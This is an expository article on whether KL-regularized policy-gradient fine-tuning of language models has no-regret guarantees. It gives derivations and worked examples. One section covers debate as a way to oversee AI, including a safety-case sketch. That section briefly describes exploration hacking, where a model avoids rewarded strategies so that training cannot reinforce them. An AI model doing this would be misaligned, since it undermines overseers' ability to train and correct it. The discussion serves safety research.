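# Whether policy-gradient fine-tuning of language models is a no-regret algorithm

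## What is a no-regret algorithm, and why ask whether fine-tuning is one?

Online learning studies learners that make repeated decisions in an environment they do not know in advance. Such a learner is usually judged by its regret, which is how much more reward it would have earned by following the single best policy in hindsight in every round. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round goes to zero whatever rewards the environment produces. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, traces the idea to work by Hannan in 1957 and treats having no regret as a lower bound on rationality, since a player who best-responds also has no regret.

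Developers first train large language models to predict text, then commonly fine-tune them with reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, a reward function scores the answers, and a policy-gradient method adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Fine-tuning is therefore also a long series of decisions and rewards. The training objective often includes a penalty that makes the procedure resemble multiplicative weights, a classic no-regret algorithm, so one may ask whether fine-tuning has the same guarantee.

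### The online learning protocol

A learner has $k$ actions and plays $T$ rounds. In round $t$:

1. The learner fixes a policy $\pi_t$, a probability distribution over the actions.
2. The environment fixes a reward $r_t(a)$ between 0 and 1 for every action $a$. It may know $\pi_t$ and all earlier play, but not the coming random draw.
3. The learner draws an action from $\pi_t$ and collects its reward.
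4. The learner sees the rewards of all $k$ actions and computes $\pi_{t+1}$.

Regret is the difference between two totals of expected reward:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,r_t(a)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a}\pi_t(a)\,r_t(a).$$

The policy $\pi$ that attains the maximum is the comparator. It stays the same in every round, and because its total is linear in its probabilities, some best comparator always puts all its weight on one action. Here is a run of three rounds with two actions, A and B:

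| Round | Reward of A | Reward of B | Learner's probability of A | Learner's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | | 1.1 |

The best fixed policy plays A throughout and earns 2. The learner's expected reward is 1.1, so its regret is 0.9, or 0.3 per round. A learner that knew the rewards in advance and switched actions every round would have earned 3, but regret is measured only against the best fixed policy.

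Three rounds can't show whether an algorithm is no-regret, because the definition concerns how regret grows with the number of rounds, $T$. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the learner's average shortfall per round against the comparator stays constant. If it grows like $\sqrt{T}$, it might be 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average shortfall falls from 0.1 to 0.01. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which an algorithm is no-regret if its regret on the worst possible sequence of bounded rewards is $o(T)$, meaning it grows more slowly than $T$.

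That definition is demanding because it covers the worst case. Take the rule "follow the leader", which always plays the action with the highest total reward so far. Hartline notes that this rule is optimal when each round's rewards are independent draws from one unknown distribution. But suppose an adversary sets the rewards for two actions. In the first round, it gives a reward of 0 to the action the rule picks and one half to the other. In every later round, it gives 0 to the current leader and 1 to the other action, so the lead changes each time. The rule earns 0 in every round, while playing either action throughout earns about $T/2$. An adversary can defeat any deterministic rule in a similar way, by predicting each choice and giving it a reward of 0, so a learner that faces arbitrary rewards has to randomize.

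Even so, the guarantee is limited in two ways. First, a learner could earn nearly $T$ on that alternating sequence by alternating too, but a no-regret algorithm is guaranteed only about half as much, because no fixed policy does better. Second, the comparator is evaluated on the rewards that actually occurred. If the environment is an opponent, regret ignores how that opponent would have reacted to a different policy.

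### Fine-tuning as a series of rounds

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, treat fine-tuning as a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which the learner sees some context before it acts. The context is a prompt $x$ from a distribution $\mu$. The action is a whole response $y$, from the first token to the last, and the language model with weights $\theta$ is the policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This suits a model that gives one answer to one question; an agent that acts, observes and acts again fits it less neatly. To complete the analogy, count each update of the weights as a round, with $\pi_t$ the policy before update $t$ and $r_t(x,y)$ the reward function in force at that moment. Regret becomes

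$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{y}\big(\pi(y\mid x)-\pi_t(y\mid x)\big)\,r_t(x,y)\Big].$$

The comparator here can be any rule that assigns each prompt a distribution over responses, so it can pick the best response to every prompt separately. If that comparator is too strong, we can limit it to policies the network can represent. Fine-tuning differs from the protocol in the last step, because the learner sees rewards only for the responses it sampled (bandit feedback) rather than for every action (full feedback).

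The basic update rule is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992 and underlies PPO and GRPO, two methods in wide use for language models. It moves the weights a small step along the gradient of expected reward $J(\pi_\theta)$:

$$\nabla J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

In practice, the developer samples a batch of responses, computes for each the change in weights that would most raise its log-probability, multiplies that change by the response's reward, and averages the results to estimate the gradient. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, wrong answers contribute nothing, so a batch with no right answers gives an estimate of zero.

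Most recipes hold the policy near some reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The measure of distance is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(\ln\pi(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that the reference policy finds improbable. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses and the new policy splits it 80 to 20, the divergence is $0.8\ln 1.6+0.2\ln 0.4\approx 0.19$ nats. Training then maximizes $J(\pi)-\frac{1}{\eta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where a small $\eta$ means a tight leash. Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it stabilizes optimization and it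 helps to preserve behaviour that the model already had.

Regret here means the regret of the training process, which changes the policy by updating the weights. A finished model with frozen weights has a separate regret when it plays a repeated game within its context window. Park and Ozdaglar cite experiments of this second kind, in which off-the-shelf language models incurred linear regret when the rewards did not come from a fixed random process.

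### Fixed and changing rewards

Much of the recent progress in reasoning models comes from rewards that a program can check. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, list numerical solutions and machine-verifiable proofs in mathematics, and automated test cases for code. Such a checker gives the same verdict on the same answer in the first update and the last, so the reward is fixed. (Fresh prompts in each batch do not alter this, as long as they come from the same distribution.) Write $J^\star$ for the highest expected reward that any policy can reach. Under a fixed reward, regret reduces to

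$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J^\star-J(\pi_t)\big),$$

the area between the learning curve and its ceiling. Any method that converges to the optimum has sublinear regret automatically, because the average of a sequence that tends to zero also tends to zero. What remains open is the speed. If the gap after $t$ updates is $1/t$, total regret grows only like $\ln T$; if it is $1/\sqrt{t}$, like $2\sqrt{T}$. A run that sits at an expected reward of 0.4 for 10,000 updates, when 0.9 is attainable, has accumulated 5,000 units of regret on that plateau, even if it later reaches the top.

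The reward changes when its source is also learning. The source may be a judge model that the developer retrains during the run, or a rival model that trains to find faults in the learner's answers. Li and colleagues point to large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model critiques a proof and another critiques the critique. If the critics train alongside the prover, the same proof may earn full marks early in the run and fail later. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the usual mistake, which is to justify using single-agent algorithms in games by treating the other players as part of the environment, even when all the players are learning at once. That justification holds when the other players are frozen.

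Convergence under a fixed reward therefore proves little about changing rewards. Follow the leader, for example, is optimal against independent draws from one distribution but earns nothing against an adversary. When the reward changes, there may be no optimum to converge to, but the no-regret property still makes sense because it must hold for every sequence of rewards, including those a learning opponent generates.

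### From no regret to equilibrium

The no-regret guarantee matters most when several learners play against each other. Suppose $n$ players repeat a game for $T$ rounds. In round $t$, player $i$ uses policy $\pi_i^t$, the others use $\pi_{-i}^t$, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint play from which no player gains by committing in advance to a fixed strategy. Hartline proves that no player has regret exactly when the empirical distribution of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

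The proof needs little more than the definitions. Imagine a mediator who picks one of the $T$ rounds uniformly at random and has everyone play as they did in that round. If player $i$ goes along, the expected payoff is $\frac1T\sum_t u_i(\pi_i^t,\pi_{-i}^t)$. If player $i$ commits instead to a fixed action $a'$, it is $\frac1T\sum_t u_i(a',\pi_{-i}^t)$. The best such commitment therefore gains

$$\max_{a'}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(a',\pi_{-i}^t)-u_i(\pi_i^t,\pi_{-i}^t)\big]=\frac{\mathrm{Regret}_T^{(i)}}{T}.$$

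If every player's regret is sublinear, the right-hand side goes to zero, and average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. At any finite $T$, the regret per round is exactly how far average play is from such an equilibrium. The argument requires the worst-case form of the guarantee because the sequence each player faces depends on how the others learn, and nobody can describe it in advance.

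A coarse correlated equilibrium can be a poor outcome. Garrido-Merchán warns that writers often say that no-regret self-play reaches correlated equilibria, a stricter notion in which no player gains by changing its play after hearing the mediator's recommendation. Hartline describes a game in which a patient opponent exploits multiplicative weights and similar algorithms. The opponent plays one move for half the rounds, so the learner settles on a reply, and then switches. The learner keeps using its old reply because its accumulated totals still favor it. The opponent averages about 1 per round, compared with 0 from the best strategy it could openly commit to.

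No-regret learning has a much stronger guarantee in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Let $v$ be the first player's average payoff, and suppose that both players' regret per round is at most $\epsilon$. Then no fixed action earns the first player more than $v+\epsilon$ against the second player's average policy, and no fixed action by the second player reduces the payoff of the first player's average policy below $v-\epsilon$. So if both players use their average policies, neither can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by deviating. These policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which each is nearly a best response to the other. This result applies to the average policies, but a developer would normally ship the policy from the final round, when the policies may still be cycling.

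### What oversight by debate needs from training

Debate is a zero-sum game that researchers have proposed for supervising models whose work people cannot check directly. Two models argue over whether an answer is correct, a human judges the exchange, and the winner gets the reward. Most of the theory concerns what good players would do. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) objects that this work has largely ignored learning, and that training may never find a winning strategy for the honest side even if one exists.

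*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) states most clearly what depends on training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The first of the safety case's four key claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game. This is an equilibrium over policies, in which neither debater could raise its expected payoff by switching to another set of weights.

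They acknowledge that their evidence for this claim is thin. To show that training has settled into a local equilibrium, a developer could observe diminishing returns and check that the outputs look roughly reasonable. To show that the local equilibrium is close to a global one, they can cite a result that equilibria of tabular leader-follower games, where each strategy has its own entry in a table, are computable in polynomial time. But they note that debate between language models is not tabular, and that it remains very uncertain whether stochastic gradient descent would reach such an equilibrium in a realistic time. They have no good evidence that training avoids local minima, and they don't know how to rule out exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain well-rewarded strategies so that training cannot reinforce them.

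The same safety case also uses regret after deployment, when the agent continues to train. Buhl and colleagues bound its total loss relative to an aligned system by a term that grows as $\sqrt{T}$, which is a no-regret rate, provided that the training objective is perfect. If the debate-trained system errs on some fraction of cases even at equilibrium, the bound gains a second term proportional to $T$, which further training under the same rules cannot remove.

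The sketch is written for the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). A prover splits a claim into subclaims, an estimator assigns them probabilities, and the prover picks a subclaim on which to continue. The central result is about Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader (here the prover) commits to a strategy and a follower best-responds. Under the protocol's conditions, the prover answers correctly with probability above $1-5\epsilon$ in every such equilibrium that is accurate to within $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the debate and $\rho$ measures how far small errors in the subclaims can sway the main claim. That tolerance is very small. With $\rho=4$ (the paper's figure for a majority verdict that two thirds of the studies support), $d=5$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the result requires that neither side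 be able to gain more than about 0.00001 by changing strategy, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1.

No-regret training would provide much of this. Suppose that the prover has no regret and that the estimator stays close to a best response throughout. To keep it close, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several estimator updates for each prover update. An honest prover could have secured roughly $1/\rho^{d+1}$ per debate against any estimator, so the learning prover's average reward must approach at least that. But against a near-best response, a prover earns little more than $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions it answers correctly. Both bounds can hold only if the prover's accuracy, averaged over the run, is close to one. This argument works only once regret per round is small compared with $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which is 1/4096 in the example above. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume standard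 training methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games, and the question is whether the policy gradient is such a method.

A better debate protocol could make training easier. Li and colleagues design one in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does, and they remark that training for such equilibria is much more stable and tractable in practice. A debater's best strategy then stays the same as its opponent changes, though gradient descent still has to find it. Another approach is to change the learning algorithm. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) applies regret minimization, the standard framework for repeated games, to debate, where there are far too many possible arguments to list. According to Lechner and colleagues, the resulting strategies are efficient and have no regret, but they rely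 on an optimization oracle, a subroutine that solves the search over arguments. Lechner and colleagues also doubt that equilibrium is enough when the debaters must learn what the judge accepts. They construct problems that cooperating debaters learn after a constant number of mistakes but opposed debaters can never learn.

The convergence claim has not been proved for the training that laboratories actually run. The UK's AI Security Institute, where the safety case originated, lists the missing results as open problems in its research agenda. The questions on the institute's *Learning Theory* page include whether theory can be used to detect that a model is stuck at a local minimum, and whether some critical learning rate would guarantee that debate fine-tuning converges to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy.

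## Why does KL-regularized reinforcement learning resemble multiplicative weights?

If the KL term penalizes divergence from the previous round's policy, and each round of training finds the exact optimum of the penalized objective, then the new policy is the one that multiplicative weights would have produced from the same rewards. The case for expecting no regret from fine-tuning starts with this result.

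Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, keeps a probability for every action. After each round it multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the action's reward in that round and $\eta$ is a learning rate, then rescales the results to sum to one. With $\eta=1$, the probability of an action that earned 1 grows by a factor of about 2.72 relative to that of an action that earned 0. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) gives an equivalent rule under the name weighted majority.

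### The penalized update in closed form

The training objective is an average over prompts. A policy that can set its distribution separately for each prompt maximizes the average by maximizing every term, so it is enough to follow one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. (A neural network lacks this freedom, because all prompts share its weights.) In round $t$ the learner takes its latest policy $\pi_t$ as the reference policy and solves

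$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{\sum_y \pi(y)\,r_t(y)-\frac{1}{\eta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big\}.$$

The solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)=\frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta r_t(y)}}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_y\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta r_t(y)}.$$

To verify this, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r_t(y)=\frac1\eta\big[\ln\pi_{t+1}(y)-\ln\pi_t(y)+\ln Z_t\big]$. Substitute that expression into the objective. The terms in $\ln\pi_t$ cancel, and the objective becomes

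$$\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\ln Z_t-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})\Big].$$

The number $Z_t$ does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi_{t+1}$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi_{t+1}$ is the only maximizer. This policy is exactly the multiplicative weights update, with the inverse of the penalty weight as its learning rate.

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the update, because $Z_t$ absorbs it. A developer can therefore replace each response's reward with its advantage, which is the reward minus the average reward under the current policy, and get the same update. Because the update only multiplies probabilities, it can't raise a response's probability from zero. Language models avoid this problem because their softmax output gives every token some probability, as *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*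 (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Now repeat the update, each time replacing the reference policy by the latest policy (a reference reset). The exponentials multiply, so their exponents add:

$$\pi_{T+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y)\,\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(y)\Big).$$

The policy after $T$ rounds depends only on the initial policy and each response's total reward, so the order of the rewards does not matter.

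This procedure is policy mirror descent. Mirror descent is a general optimization method that balances improvement at each step against distance from the current point, and the user chooses how to measure that distance. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, develop the method for reinforcement learning with any Bregman divergence, a family of distance-like measures that includes the KL divergence. The exponential comes from choosing KL. With half the squared Euclidean distance, the learner would instead add $\eta r_t(y)$ to each probability and then project the result back onto the set of distributions. The method is called "descent" even when the learner maximizes reward, a convention that Huang and colleagues take from Shani and colleagues (2020), Xiao (2022) and Lan (2023).

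### The regret bound, step by step

The proof tracks the KL divergence from a comparator $\pi$ to the learner's policy, which starts at $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)$ and cannot fall below zero. In any round where the learner does much worse than the comparator, the update reduces this divergence, so the learner cannot keep doing much worse for long.

First, the definition of KL and the closed form give the exact change in one round:

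$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})=\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}=\eta\sum_y\pi(y)\,r_t(y)-\ln Z_t.$$

The first term on the right is $\eta$ times the comparator's reward. The learner's own reward has to come out of $\ln Z_t$.

Regard $\ln Z_t$ as a function of $\eta$. At $\eta=0$ it is zero, and its slope there is the learner's expected reward, $\sum_y\pi_t(y)r_t(y)$. Its second derivative at any $\eta$ is the variance of the reward under the reweighted policy. A quantity confined to the interval from 0 to 1 has variance at most 1/4, so Taylor's theorem gives

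$$\ln Z_t\;\le\;\eta\sum_y\pi_t(y)\,r_t(y)+\frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

This inequality is Hoeffding's lemma. Combining it with the previous line and dividing by $\eta$,

$$\sum_y\big(\pi(y)-\pi_t(y)\big)\,r_t(y)\;\le\;\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{8}.$$

The left side is the learner's shortfall in round $t$. When these inequalities are added over all $T$ rounds, every intermediate KL term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the first and last survive. The last one enters with a minus sign, so dropping it keeps the inequality true:

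$$\mathrm{Regret}_T\;\le\;\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A small $\eta$ makes the first term large, because the learner takes long to reach the comparator. A large $\eta$ inflates the second, because the learner overreacts to each round. The two terms are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{8D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)/T}$, which is also where their sum is smallest, and then

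$$\mathrm{Regret}_T\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{T\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)}{2}}.$$

Regret per round thus falls like $1/\sqrt T$. The argument assumes nothing about $r_t$ except that its values lie between 0 and 1, so $r_t$ may even depend on $\pi_t$. The bound therefore covers a reward that changes because a judge or an opponent is learning. With many prompts, the inequality holds for each one, and averaging over prompts gives the bound in terms of the averaged KL divergence.

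The bound holds for every comparator at once, and it is tighter for comparators near the starting policy. If the learner starts with two responses at equal probability, a comparator that always gives the first one lies $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats away, while one that mixes them 80 to 20 is only 0.19 nats away. For a single response to which the initial model gives probability $p$, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$, so a good starting model lowers the bound. (How large this number gets for long responses decides what the bound is worth in practice.)

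For any fixed $\eta$, the term $\eta T/8$ grows in proportion to $T$, so multiplicative weights has no regret only if $\eta$ is smaller for longer runs. A developer who knows the number of updates in advance can set $\eta$ once. Otherwise, the developer can use one of the standard fixes that Even-Dar and colleagues list, which are to lower $\eta$ over time or to guess the number of updates and restart with a larger guess whenever the run exceeds it.

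### A worked example

This example uses the same three rounds of rewards as the first example of regret. A earns 1 in the first and third rounds, B earns 1 in the second, and the other action earns 0 each time. The two actions start with equal probabilities, and $\eta=1$.

| Round | Rewards (A, B) | Probability of A | Expected reward | KL from "always A" to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
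| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.313 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| After round 3 | | 0.731 | | 0.313 |

After round 1, A has weight $0.5e$ and B has weight 0.5, so the probability of A rises to $e/(e+1)\approx0.731$. The reward for B in round 2 makes the two totals equal, so the policy returns to equal probabilities. The learner earns 1.269 in all. Always playing A earns 2, so the regret is 0.731.

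The regret bound is $0.693/1+3/8\approx1.07$. It is loose mostly because the proof drops the final KL term. Keeping that term lowers the bound to $(0.693-0.313)+0.375=0.755$, just above the actual regret.

### When the reward is fixed

If the reward function is the same in every round, exact updates achieve better regret than $\sqrt T$. Leaving the policy unchanged incurs no penalty and keeps the expected reward at $J(\pi_t)$, so the optimum of the penalized objective is at least $J(\pi_t)$. The penalty is never negative, so $J(\pi_{t+1})\ge J(\pi_t)$. The total probability of the optimal responses also never decreases, because the update multiplies their probabilities by the largest factor that any response receives.

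The rate comes from another look at $\ln Z_t$. At its maximum, the penalized objective equals $\frac1\eta\ln Z_t$, and its value there is $J(\pi_{t+1})$ minus a penalty. Hence $\ln Z_t\le\eta J(\pi_{t+1})$. Use this in place of Hoeffding's lemma, add up the rounds as before, and the result is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J^\star-J(\pi_{t+1})\big)\;\le\;\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_1)}{\eta}$$

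for any optimal policy $\pi^\star$. The term $\eta T/8$ has disappeared. It was the price of choosing $\pi_{t+1}$ with $r_t$ in view and then meeting $r_{t+1}$ instead, and under a fixed reward the two are the same. The right side does not grow with $T$ at all, so the total regret of an endless run is finite. Since the gaps never increase, the last one is no larger than their average, which gives a guarantee for the final policy as well.

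Huang and colleagues express this guarantee through coverage, which measures how readily a policy produces optimal responses. Let $Y^\star_x$ be the set of optimal responses to prompt $x$. The coverage of the initial policy is

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{1}{\pi_1(Y^\star_x\mid x)}\Big],$$

the average number of samples needed to see one optimal response, so lower is better. For $\pi^\star$, take the initial policy restricted to optimal responses and rescaled. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is the average of $\ln\big(1/\pi_1(Y^\star_x\mid x)\big)$. Because the logarithm is concave, this is at most $\ln C$. After $t$ exact updates, therefore,

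$$J^\star-J(\pi_{t+1})\;\le\;\frac{\ln C}{\eta t}.$$

Suppose answers are right or wrong and the initial model gets one sample in 100 right on every prompt. Then $\ln C\approx4.6$, and with $\eta=1$ the gap is at most 0.1 after 46 updates. Actual progress is faster than this bound. Each update multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e$, so from odds of 1 to 99 the success rate reaches about 60% after five updates and more than 99% after ten. Because the number of updates needed grows with $\ln C$, a model that is right once in 10,000 samples needs only about twice as many exact updates as one that is right once in 100.

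### When the reference policy never moves

Many recipes keep the original model as the reference policy throughout. If each round were solved exactly for the latest reward, the policy would be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta r_t(y)}.$$

Only $r_t$ appears in this formula. The learner has forgotten every earlier reward, and the regret guarantee goes with them.

An example with two actions shows that regret can grow linearly. Let the reference policy give A and B equal probability, let the penalty weight be 1, so that $\eta=1$, and let the rewards alternate between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. From the second round on, the learner plays the action that was rewarded last with probability 0.731, but the other action earns the reward, so the learner collects $1/(1+e)\approx0.27$ per round. Either fixed action collects 0.5 per round on average, so regret grows by about 0.23 per round.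 Rewards could alternate like this if a developer retrained the judge each round to resist whichever style of argument the model had just adopted.

Changing the penalty weight does not help. With learning rate $\eta$, the learner's shortfall per round is $\frac12-\frac{1}{1+e^{\eta}}$ on the alternating rewards, and $\frac{1}{1+e^{\eta}}$ if A earns 1 and B earns 0 in every round. These add up to one half for every $\eta$, so the learner falls short by at least a quarter per round on at least one of the two sequences. A heavier penalty, which means a smaller $\eta$, reduces the shortfall on the alternating rewards by making the learner respond less to any reward.

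With reference resets, a single setting handles both sequences. The best $\eta$ for two equally likely actions and 1,000 rounds is $\sqrt{8\ln2/1000}\approx0.0745$, for which the bound is 18.6. Direct calculation gives these totals:

| Reference policy | $\eta$ | Regret after 1,000 alternating rounds | Regret after 1,000 rounds in which A always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset every round | 0.0745 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
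| Reset every round | 1 | 116 | 1.0 |
| Never moves | 0.0745 | 18.6 | 481 |
| Never moves | 1 | 231 | 269 |

The second row shows that resets alone are not enough to keep regret low. With $\eta=1$, the learner adjusts too much after each round, and its regret on the alternating sequence is close to the upper bound of 126 for that learning rate.

The guarantee requires the algorithm to retain past rewards, and moving the reference is one way to do this. Another is to keep the reference at $\pi_1$ but maximize the sum of all rewards so far, minus the penalty. The closed form then gives a policy proportional to $\pi_1(y)\exp(\eta\sum_t r_t(y))$, the same policy that resetting the reference produces. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) places the first method in the mirror descent family and the second in the dual averaging family, also called follow the regularized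 leader.

Mirror descent and dual averaging coincide when every update is exact, but mirror descent keeps its memory of past feedback in the latest policy, while dual averaging needs the feedback itself. *Policy as Data* (Peng, Gordon and Brantley, 2026) presents a practical version of dual averaging for simulated robots and Atari games. The method stores estimated advantages from past rounds, fits one model to all of them, and turns the model's scores into a policy through a softmax. With the advantage estimates that PPO uses, it beat PPO on six of eight robot tasks and eight of twelve games. However, it keeps only a sliding window of recent rounds because old advantage estimates grow stale.

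When the reward is fixed, there is little to forget, but the choice of reference still matters. The closed form implies that $T$ exact updates with resets at learning rate $\eta$ produce the same policy as one exact update at learning rate $T\eta$. With a fixed reference, a developer can therefore approach the optimum only by weakening the penalty. At $\eta=1$, the model that starts with one right answer in 100 reaches a 2.7% success rate and stays there however many rounds follow. This trade-off is central to Huang and colleagues' case for resets, which is that each round can keep a strong penalty, making it easier to solve, while progress accumulates across rounds.

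No real run solves a round completely, so the counterexample describes the objective more than the training. A run takes one or a few gradient steps from its current weights before it draws new responses, and those weights carry traces of earlier rewards even if the reference stays put. A simple model of such a run charges two penalties, one of weight $\lambda$ to the fixed reference and one of weight $1/\alpha$ to the latest policy, where $\alpha$ is a step size. Geist and colleagues mention this combination as a case their theory leaves open. For a single decision it has a closed form. Write $\ell_t(y)=\ln\pi_t(y)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for how far training has moved a response's log-probability. Up to a constant shared by all responses,

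$$\ell_{t+1}(y)=\frac{\ell_t(y)+\alpha\,r_t(y)}{1+\alpha\lambda}.$$

The policy adds up rewards as multiplicative weights does, but it gradually discounts older ones. With $\alpha=\lambda=0.1$, a reward loses about 1% of its influence per round and half of it in 70 rounds. Setting $\lambda=0$ removes the discounting and gives multiplicative weights, while a very large $\alpha$ gives the rule in the counterexample, which discards earlier rewards. Under a fixed reward, the policy converges to a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, and its expected reward stays below that of the best response by a constant amount. Its regret is therefore linear for any fixed positive $\lambda$, and a no-regret guarantee would require $\lambda$ to shrink as runs get longer.

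That is a failure only if reward is all the developer wants. The developer may also want the model to stay close to the original, because this preserves abilities that the reward function does not measure. If so, the penalty belongs in the reward, and the fair comparator is the fixed policy with the highest total reward after the penalty.

### From one decision to a sequence of tokens

So far the learner has chosen a whole response at once. A language model writes one token at a time, and its policy is a collection of distributions, one for each prefix (the prompt plus the tokens written so far). The response-level update is still well defined for such a model. For a prefix $s$, let $W_t(s)$ be the average of $e^{\eta r_t(y)}$ over responses $y$ that begin with $s$ and continue according to $\pi_t$. The update multiplies the probability of token $a$ after $s$ by $W_t(sa)/W_t(s)$. Computing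 these factors requires averaging over every possible continuation, so writing the update token by token doesn't make it easier to compute.

Even-Dar and colleagues found a more local construction for a learner that moves through a set of states, such as positions in a warehouse, while an adversary changes the rewards. They place a separate copy of multiplicative weights in every state, where it chooses only among the actions available there. A single copy that treated each complete policy as one action would have to choose among $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. That is far too many to list, and the regret bound would grow with the number of states.

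The question is what reward to give each copy. Their answer is the action's long-run value under the current policy. In text generation, this is $Q_t(s,a)$, the expected final reward if token $a$ follows prefix $s$ and $\pi_t$ writes the rest. Let $V_t(s)=\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid s)\,Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected final reward before the token is chosen. Take any response $y$ with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_H$ and prefixes $s_1,\dots,s_H$, where $s_1$ is the prompt. Appending a token leads to exactly one new prefix, so $Q_t(s_h,a_h)=V_t(s_{h+1})$, and after the final token the value is the reward $r_t(y)$. All the intermediate values then cancel in the sum

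$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[Q_t(s_h,a_h)-V_t(s_h)\big]=r_t(y)-V_t(s_1).$$

Averaging over responses drawn from the comparator $\pi$ turns the right side into $J_t(\pi)-J_t(\pi_t)$, the comparator's lead over the learner in round $t$, where $J_t$ is the expected reward under $r_t$. The left side becomes a sum of local leads, one at each prefix, weighted by how often the comparator visits that prefix. The comparator is fixed, so these weights are the same in every round. We can therefore sum over rounds separately at each prefix and apply the bound for a single decision there. This step would fail if the weights came from the learner's own visits, which change as it learns.

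At each prefix, regret is at most the local KL divergence over $\eta$, plus $\eta T/8$. Along the comparator's responses, the local KL divergences add up to the KL divergence between whole-response distributions. For responses of at most $H$ tokens, the total is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T\;\le\;\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta HT}{8},$$

or $\sqrt{HT\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)/2}$ at the best $\eta$. Working token by token thus preserves the no-regret property and raises the bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$, about 32 for responses of 1,000 tokens.

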